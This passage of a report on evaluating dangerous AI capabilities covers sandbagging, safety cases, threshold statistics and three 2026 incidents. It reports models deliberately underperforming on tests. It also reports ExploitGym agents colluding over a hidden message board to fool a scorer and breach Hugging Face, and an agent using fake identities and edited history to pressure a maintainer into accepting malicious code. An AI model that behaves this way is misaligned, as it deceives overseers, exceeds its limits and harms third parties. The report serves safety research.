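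Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. When the rules allowed it to train them, it classified two correctly. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but detection remained difficult because honest models sometimes improved as well.

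For a registry of capabilities, removing deliberate underperformance matters more than detecting it. A tester who wants to know whether a model can do something can record its score after training, without deciding whether the earlier score was dishonest. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this in the short term.

The experiment had limits. The sandbagging models had learned to hold back under particular conditions, and Taylor and colleagues caution that this may be easier to undo than underperformance in pursuit of a model's own goals. Both models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear correct answers. Demonstrations from other tasks did not work, so testers need a correct example of the task they care about. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered. Reinforcement learning might help, because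 it rewards success and so needs no worked example, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model might resist such training if it recognised the purpose.

Testers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model increased METR's confidence. Reviewing reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing, which Opus 4.6 rarely did when it recognised a test. Further training is therefore the better reply, and it restores a good deal of confidence about skills that human experts can already demonstrate.

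### Safety margins and easier tests

Developers can accept that a test score is too low and leave a margin for the error. For example, a developer worried about models that can complete 100-hour cyber tasks could act as soon as a low-effort test shows a model completing 10-hour tasks. A sevenfold elicitation gap like the one the AI Security Institute found would mean the model could actually complete 70-hour tasks, which is still below the level of concern.

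METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is under six hours, so a moderate error would probably not have changed the conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range was 40 hours under one scoring rule and more than a year of continuous work under another, which left little margin for error.

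Margins also shrink as models improve. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete on the small budget was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, newer models would use up a sevenfold margin in about 13 months. No fixed margin protects against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms can do so by any amount.

Testers can make the problem more manageable by limiting the claim. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, wants tests to establish reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". A developer could say that someone with $10,000 to spend on computing probably can't get a model to complete a certain attack. This claim is much easier to support than one about every possible user, though it needs an expiry date because computing gets cheaper.

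Another way to get a margin is to test for easier precursor skills. Like Karnofsky's cheaper tests, these tests are reassuring only when a model fails them, and the best models now pass many of them. These tests may also give less warning than developers expect. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor and the dangerous capability could appear together if the same improvement causes both. A model that narrowly fails several component tasks might also pick up the missing skills from material it reads while working.

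### Steps that every route requires

The most ambitious reply is an *inability argument*, the claim that a model couldn't cause a particular harm even without safeguards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes a direct version, which tests the dangerous action itself, from an indirect one, which shows that the model lacks a skill the action requires. For manipulation, that skill might be strategic planning.

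In the indirect version, testers look for a step A that every route to the harm includes, because a model that can't do A can't cause the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes finding such steps by drawing a diagram of the capabilities involved. If a plan needs A and then either B or C, failure at B proves little because the model could use C, but failure at A blocks both routes. Testers can then concentrate their elicitation on one task. This elicitation includes further training, which *Safety Cases* (2024) makes part of the standard argument.

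*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, assuming that a model too weak to enable these is unlikely to enable harder ones. In one scenario, a technically literate non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on two sets of tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer must also show that the tasks resemble the real work and that testers did not under-elicit the model's capabilities.

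Goemans and colleagues list ways each part could fail. For example, developers have an incentive to choose tasks their model is bad at, and a state may have better training data than the testers. They rely on monitoring after release for kinds of attack that nobody can foresee. They also suggest attaching a probability to each claim, which shows how uncertainty builds up in a long argument. Five independent premises that are each 95% likely have only a 77% chance of all being true.

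An inability argument can therefore justify considerable confidence when experts understand the harm well and the model fails badly at an unavoidable step, but much less when the model might find its own route. The argument also requires the model to fail, and the most capable models may no longer do so. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* reported in 2024 that developers' safety arguments relied mainly on inability. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has taken over the institute's simulated corporate network, and OpenAI has classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. To release models like these, a developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

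## Where to set the threshold for a match

Before a developer argues about safeguards, it has to decide whether its model has the dangerous capability. Test scores rarely settle this by themselves, so someone has to choose which result counts as a match. Dangerous models go undetected if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, developers spend time and money guarding against harmless models and may start to ignore the flags.

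The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as signals that a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A threshold for closer inspection can reasonably be much lower than one for stronger safeguards, because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. There is no standard way to set either one. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in 2024 and noted that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

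### Four ways to choose a threshold

Meta starts from a threat scenario, a description of how someone could bring about an outcome it wants to prevent, and then works out which skills a model would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives one of Meta's examples, an automated takeover of a well-protected company network. The attacker might hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. To make this possible, a model would need to solve complex capture-the-flag exercises as reliably as a professional.

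A human baseline like this gives testers something definite to measure and lets outsiders criticise the reasoning. The last step in the reasoning is the weakest here, because a model could match a professional at these exercises and still be unable to take over a network. Companies can also use a human baseline to justify lighter protection. According to METR, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyber misuse because outside assessments had put its models below a human professional on realistic attack tasks.

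Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. For instance, a developer could limit how many percentage points its model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Aviation regulators already do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

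An invented example shows how to convert a limit on risk into a limit on capability. Suppose 200 criminal groups attempt a billion-dollar cyberattack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 0.2%. If a developer will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a model reaches the threshold when it makes each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed. With 2,000 groups, the threshold would fall to 1.05 times, and with 20 it would rise to six times. Nobody knows the number of attackers well enough to choose between these thresholds.

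Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use a limit on risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Few companies have set such a limit. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve company frameworks and found none that expressed tolerable risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

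A developer that is behind its competitors has an easier option, which is to compare its model with older ones that it considers safe. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such developers, uses the leading models of early 2024 as the reference. Under the template, a developer can treat its model as posing no catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below the reference models on general benchmarks.
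- It scores well below both the reference models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer has to begin more thorough testing.

METR left the cut-offs blank but supplied reference scores. On BioLP-Bench, a biology test, experts average 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scores 33% and GPT-4o scores 20%. A developer might therefore choose a cut-off of 15%. Comparing a model with reference scores is fair only if the testing conditions match. For another biology test, METR's reference scores for AI models use the most common answer from 32 attempts, which usually scores higher than a single attempt. If a developer compared its own model's first answers with those scores, the model would look safer than it is.

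A fixed reference date also keeps the standard from loosening as the best models improve. But this method is of little use to the companies with the best models, because their scores are above the reference by definition.

Microsoft's reviewers use overall judgement to rate a capability as low, medium, high or critical against written descriptions. The company prefers such descriptions because they leave flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. A model reaches the high level for weapons if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with medium skill who is developing a known threat. It reaches the critical level if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for someone with low skill. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results meet either description.

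### Showing a danger and ruling one out

A score low enough to clear a model is usually much lower than a score that shows it is dangerous. Under METR's template, developers publish both. An *early warning threshold* is a score below which the developer is confident that the model has not reached the dangerous level. A *hazardous capability indicator* is the developer's best estimate of how a model at that level would score.

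Suppose the early warning threshold on some test is 30% and the indicator is 70%. A developer can clear a model that scores 20%, and should treat one that scores 75% as dangerous. A model that scores 50% may or may not be dangerous, so the developer has to test it more thoroughly or act as if it had the capability. METR's template puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must add protections or halt development if it can't find reasonably strong evidence that the capability is absent.

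The gap between the two scores is an early-warning margin. It needs to be wide enough to cover both weak elicitation and developers' progress between rounds of tests. That progress is hard to predict. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, so a fourfold margin would have lasted 16 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, at which the same margin would last just over nine months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

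METR's template partly addresses this by requiring developers to repeat the thorough evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one evaluated. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

### How many runs a threshold needs

A low score can also be bad luck. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen only failures can ask how high p could be before such a run became implausible. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives:

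p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Failures with no success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate of 25%. Testers need 59 failures without a success to bring the highest plausible rate below 5%. At the AI Security Institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take 5.9 billion tokens for one model on one range.

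Results that include successes are also very uncertain. According to The Decoder, an earlier version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the institute's simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. The later version is probably better, since it also completed a range that the earlier one had failed to complete. But the institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 60%.

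This uncertainty is a problem if the threshold is a success rate. Suppose a developer counts five successes in ten attempts as a match. A model with a true success rate of 30% would match about 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to match about 17% of the time. A threshold of one success is easier to defend for a long attack, because a model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by accident and an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

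The same calculation applies to thresholds for safeguards. Under its policy, one of those METR compared, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To be 95% confident that a model meets that limit, the company would need it to refuse all 59 questions in a test of 59, or answer at most one in a test of 93. Even a model that meets the limit could be risky if users can rephrase a question. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

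### How often a flag is right

If dangerous models are rare, a flag is unreliable even after more runs. Suppose 5 of every 100 models have a capability, and a test gives the wrong result for 10% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so only about a third of its flags will be right. If 50 of the 100 models had the capability, about 90% of the flags would be right. Testers should therefore take a flag more seriously when the model is at least as strong as others known to be dangerous.

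A flag that is right a third of the time can still be a good reason to act. If a miss does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds F / (F + M). A one-third chance is enough if a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, a chance just over 1% is enough.

One harm of a false alarm is the harm that safeguards do to ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. These harms are small compared with a successful attack on critical infrastructure, but they are much more certain and could affect many people.

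Two-stage testing reduces false alarms and the cost of testing. In METR's template, the developer first screens a model with cheap benchmarks, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Only a model that scores too high goes on to expensive tests, such as an uplift trial. The table shows the results for the same 100 models under three plans. In this example, the expensive test gives the wrong result 10% of the time for both dangerous and harmless models, and its errors are independent of the screen's.

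| Plan | Models that need the costly test | Dangerous models missed, out of 5 | Share of final flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly test for every model | 100 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Screen that misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones | 14 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Screen that misses 1% of dangerous models and flags 30% of harmless ones | 33 | 0.55 | 61% |

The last plan is probably the best for severe harms. It avoids two-thirds of the costly tests and adds almost no misses. The costly test can correct the screen's false alarms, but nobody will run it on a dangerous model that the screen has cleared, so the screen's threshold should be low. The benefit would be smaller if both tests tended to flag the same harmless models, because the costly test would then correct fewer of the screen's false alarms.

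### How late a warning can come

Developers keep releasing stronger models, so a capability that testers miss in one model may be easier to detect in the next. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how far past a threshold a model could be before testers notice.

Suppose all models and tests lie on one scale of danger, y. Let the threshold be at T and the tested model's true level at T + d. Testers run tests at every level and record the highest level at which they detect the capability. Let F(y) be the probability that this highest level is y or lower, and let r(y) be the sensitivity of the tests at level y.

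For the highest detection to be at level y, the tests there must detect the capability and every test above it must fail. The probability density of this outcome is therefore:

f(y) = r(y) F(y)

Since f is the derivative of F, dividing both sides by F(y) gives:

d ln F(y) / dy = r(y)

If the sensitivity is a constant k, integrating from T to T + d gives:

ln F(T + d) − ln F(T) = kd

Bova and colleagues assume that tests above the model's true level always fail. The highest detection therefore can't be above T + d, which means F(T + d) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. This leaves F(T) = exp(−kd), the probability that testers detect nothing above the threshold. The probability that they notice the crossing is:

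P(noticed) = 1 − exp(−kd)

With k = 0.5, testers have a 39% chance of noticing a model that is one level past the threshold and a 63% chance of noticing one that is two levels past it. For a model high on the scale, the highest level testers detect will be on average about 1/k levels below its true level, or two levels here.

A developer could use the same formula to choose an early-warning margin. To have a 95% chance of noticing that a model has passed the warning level before it reaches the dangerous one, the developer needs a margin of about 3/k. That is six levels if k = 0.5 and one and a half if k = 2, so better tests let a developer wait longer before acting.

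The formula also shows why the threshold should not be near the limit of what testers can measure. Bova and colleagues simulated a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. Even with the less sensitive of two sets of tests, the chance of never detecting that a model had crossed it was just under 10%. When they reduced the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to represent a lack of money for harder tests, the chance rose to 40%. When they also moved the threshold up into the poorly tested range, it rose above 80%, even with the more sensitive set.

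Putting all the hard tests beyond the threshold would give developers little warning that their models were approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. A model that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology has no single position on a scale of danger. The formula also assumes that there are no false alarms, and that failing the harder tests doesn't change a model's chance of passing the easier ones. Sandbagging would break the last assumption, since it could make a model fail many tests at once. The true chance of noticing could then be much lower than the formula gives.

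Nobody has measured k for a real set of tests either. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and explained why they could not convert the results into sensitivities. The formula is useful for comparing testing plans, but developers should not use it to calculate how much warning they will get.

### How companies applied their levels in 2026

OpenAI bases its two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical, on threats. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given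 only a general goal. Neither definition includes a success rate or says how many systems count as "many", so someone has to judge whether a model's test results are enough to place it at a given level.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company still paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights.

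On 18 August, OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, after further evaluations, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI kept the Critical designation when it updated Astra's system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) on 29 September.

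This was a sensible way to handle a result between the two scores. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, Astra would have gone about three more weeks without some of the stricter controls. If the later tests had cleared the model, the company would have lost some time on part of its work. But OpenAI's wording gave outsiders little to check. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, which would justify different precautions.

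Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, also depend on judgement, because the company no longer commits in advance to a decisive test. CB-1 and CB-2 replaced two broader levels, which METR quotes from an earlier version of the policy. The lower level covered significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher covered substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme that already had experts.

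Anthropic also rates overall risk in words. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised one rating from "very low" to "low". The rating covers hazards smaller than a catastrophe, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A threshold based only on test scores would not have included this evidence, which showed what the models did when nobody intended them to attack anyone. But readers can't tell how many more incidents would raise the rating again.

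### Whether fixed scores or judgement work better

The best evidence for fixed scores concerns accountability. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what would count as meaningful, so outsiders could not easily predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its promises.

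Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, not what the companies did, so the grades do not show that judgement leads to worse decisions. The grading itself also involved some judgement. A company could publish an exact number that was far too high and still do well on this criterion.

Bova and colleagues describe how judgement can fail under a tight deadline, when people may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and then focus on justifying the dismissal. A fixed score makes such a dismissal harder to hide. But it also forces a developer to act on a test that has become too easy, or to clear a model that narrowly passed every test but has a dangerous combination of skills.

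Researchers could compare the two methods by applying both to the same models. A developer would publish a cut-off before testing. A panel would then review all the evidence, without knowing the cut-off, and estimate the probability that the model has the capability. Later, stronger elicitation or an uplift trial would give better evidence of whether it does. Researchers could count the misses and false alarms under each method and compare how early each gave a warning. They could also check whether the panel's estimates were accurate. For example, about one in five of the models it gave a 20% chance should turn out to have the capability.

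A second panel, with no stake in the release, should review the same evidence. If the company's reviewers consistently gave lower probabilities than the outsiders, and were wrong more often, that would strongly support fixed scores. If the cut-offs repeatedly cleared models that had worried both panels and later proved capable, judgement would look better than fixed scores. Nobody outside government could run this comparison on a secret threshold, such as one based on the classified US cyber benchmark.

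Testing real models alone would probably not settle the question soon, because only cases where the two methods disagree can show which is better. Even if one method were right every time, reaching the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test would take six disagreements. Researchers could get results faster by training some models to have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, leaving others without it, and seeing which method tells the two groups apart more accurately. In the meantime, developers could clear models that score below a fixed, published threshold without further testing, and use judgement for those that score above it.

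## How unlisted capabilities have come to light

Thresholds only help with capabilities that somebody has already listed. In July 2026, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute each discovered that AI agents had done something unexpected during a test meant to measure something else.

Surprises like these come in three kinds, and each calls for a different change to a registry:

- A listed capability reaches a higher level than people expected. The entry already exists, so the developer only has to apply it.
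- A model combines capabilities in a way that nobody has tested. It may have looked safe on each separate test, so the registry needs a test of the combination.
- A model has a dangerous capability of a kind that is missing from the list, and the registry needs a new entry.

The table sorts three cases from 2026, using the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named as the list.

| Case | Already listed | What was new | What revealed it | Time taken |
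|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra, August | Cyber-offence | A higher level of the same capability | OpenAI's own tests | A few days |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July | Cyber-offence | Hacking by a large group of cooperating agents | The victim, then a security alert at OpenAI | 9 days from the first intrusion, 69 from the first message between agents |
| The AI Security Institute's cyber tests, July | Cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation | Hacking combined with sustained deception aimed at a real person | General security monitoring | 3 days |

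The Astra case was the simplest. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's first warning came from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. OpenAI says further investigation showed that the model could break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system. The company already had an entry for this capability, with a level and required safeguards, so it knew what to do next.

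### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

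Agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared service that supplied them with software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

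Hacking was a widespread concern, but cooperation between agents on this scale was not. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

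It is less clear how much stronger the group was overall. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to involving an unlisted kind of capability. Cooperation between agents is not one of Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities, and it is not a main entry in the lists of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind compared earlier. OpenAI knew that its models could cooperate, because it had trained them to do so through an official tool, but it had not treated this skill as something that could make hacking more dangerous. The breach is therefore best described as a new combination of capabilities, one of which was a familiar skill that nobody had listed as a danger.

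OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during training. The table shows the signs that reached people, as OpenAI describes them.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the research network, and responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
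| 4–5 July | The shared service fails under heavy use, and responders find that agents have gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds the service, closes the known routes and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI contacts it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI stops the test and connects the two incidents |

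The response of 5–6 July is the clearest example of a company patching flaws without following up on the warning they gave. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found in the service, but on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were exchanging messages through it in a new way. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much the communication mattered, although responders had identified the board on 27 June.

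A registry entry for unauthorised cooperation might have helped here, but only if it had specified what action to take. The on-call staff in June already knew that agents were using a message board, but they had no rule that made this a reason to stop.

The discovery also depended on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. If Hugging Face had not been investigating too, OpenAI could easily have taken longer to make the connection.

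Most of this account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and looked almost entirely at records from 7 July onwards. Their remit did not cover the incidents during training or the quality of OpenAI's response. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Still, the parts of OpenAI's account that matter most here are unflattering to the company, which makes them easier to believe.

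### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later the same month, the AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people or organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

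In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

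In December 2025, the UK government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The test conditions may explain part of the change since then. In the later tests, the institute gave the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

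Shevlane and colleagues' list covers every part of this event, so the event was a new combination of known parts. Anthropic's own list, however, has no main entry for hacking or manipulation, and the nearest is its entry on misaligned models. A developer relying on a short list could therefore see an event like this as entirely new, even though others had named its parts three years earlier.

The incident is weaker evidence of capability than it first appears, because although the agent planned and carried out a long deception, the person it was trying to persuade did not believe it. The incident is stronger evidence of propensity, though the institute does not yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

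The institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. No test score would have revealed any of this, because the range measured only progress on the task.

### Departures from a trend

Testers can also raise an alarm without naming a danger, by checking whether a model is further ahead than its release date would suggest. They need a measure and a history of scores, but no list of harms. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, and a new model completes tasks *R* times as long as the trend predicts, then:

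months ahead of trend = *d* × log₂ *R*

If a model completes tasks three times as long as predicted, how alarming the result is depends on which trend the tester uses. The model is about 7 months ahead if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and about 13 months ahead if it is 8 months.

The AI Security Institute estimated those two doubling times for cyber tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. The jump was probably real. When the Institute left out any one earlier model, the faster estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend did not depend on a single unusual result. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview around 7 months ahead of trend.

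Such an alarm shows that old assumptions about timing are no longer reliable. A developer that expected to need stronger security in a year should consider whether it needs it now. The alarm does not show which skill improved, or whether the improvement would matter against a well-defended network. The institute could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

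The institute published these results in May, two months before the breach of Hugging Face. They were a good reason to guard cyber tests more closely, but nothing in them suggested that agents would start working together. Each model received its tasks separately, so an ability to cooperate would not have affected the scores.

Saturation is another problem. The longest task in the institute's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limited budget. The suite can show that such a model is above the trend but not by how much, and a much stronger successor could get the same score.

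Testers who track many trends will also get false alarms. Suppose they follow 20 unrelated skills and investigate any result high enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm for each new model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Combining the skills into one index reduces this problem but can hide a narrow danger. In a simple average of 15 tests, a 30-point jump on one test raises the average by only two points. Watching the separate scores and then looking for the same jump in a different set of tests works better. Epoch AI's index allowed such a check for Mythos Preview.

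### From a finding to an entry

To turn a finding into a registry entry, testers reproduce it, build a safe test for it, set a threshold and then run the test on older models.

Rare behaviour can take many runs to reproduce. If Mythos 5 acts out of bounds in 21% of runs, and the runs are independent, testers need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3%, they need 99.

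To test safely, testers have to simulate the internet and the people on it. Results from older models help show whether a new model is worse or whether testers have only just started looking.

To complete the entry, someone would have to decide what rate requires action. Even at a rate of 3%, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks without safeguards would expect agents to act out of bounds in about 30 of them.

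The AI Security Institute is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff may have missed. This takes far fewer resources than running old models again, since the transcripts already exist. In October, the institute published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project.

After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is encouraging for the products, but a model that behaves well because of its instructions is still capable of compromising those systems.

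Another risk is that developers train a model on the incident and then test it for the same behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "honeypot" evaluation, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Six days after publishing the card, the company revised it to clarify how that evaluation relates to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

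OpenAI's two evaluations measure what models tend to do. A registry entry for the capability itself would need to measure what a group of agents can do that one agent can't. Testers could give one agent a budget of 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack, then give ten agents 10 million each and a way to communicate. If the group succeeded much more often, cooperation would be adding more than extra computing power. The threshold could be the point where a group reaches a dangerous level that a single agent does not.

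This test should also be run on older models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July breach, although the internal research model carried out most of it. OpenAI already sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that the agents in the breach lacked, but a registry would still be misleading if it recorded the new capability only for the internal model.

Testers also need to find a behaviour's cause, or they may fix only the place where it appeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned changes would reliably fix the cause. In this case, OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes learned to use improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced the habit, so repairing one shared service in early July could not have removed it.

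### Longer lists, search or monitoring

These cases favour recording what agents do during a test and giving someone the authority to stop it. Monitoring or a victim revealed each of the July incidents, and a test score would not have revealed either. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' written reasoning, and estimates that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate already knowing what to look for, so the system may do less well against an unforeseen problem.

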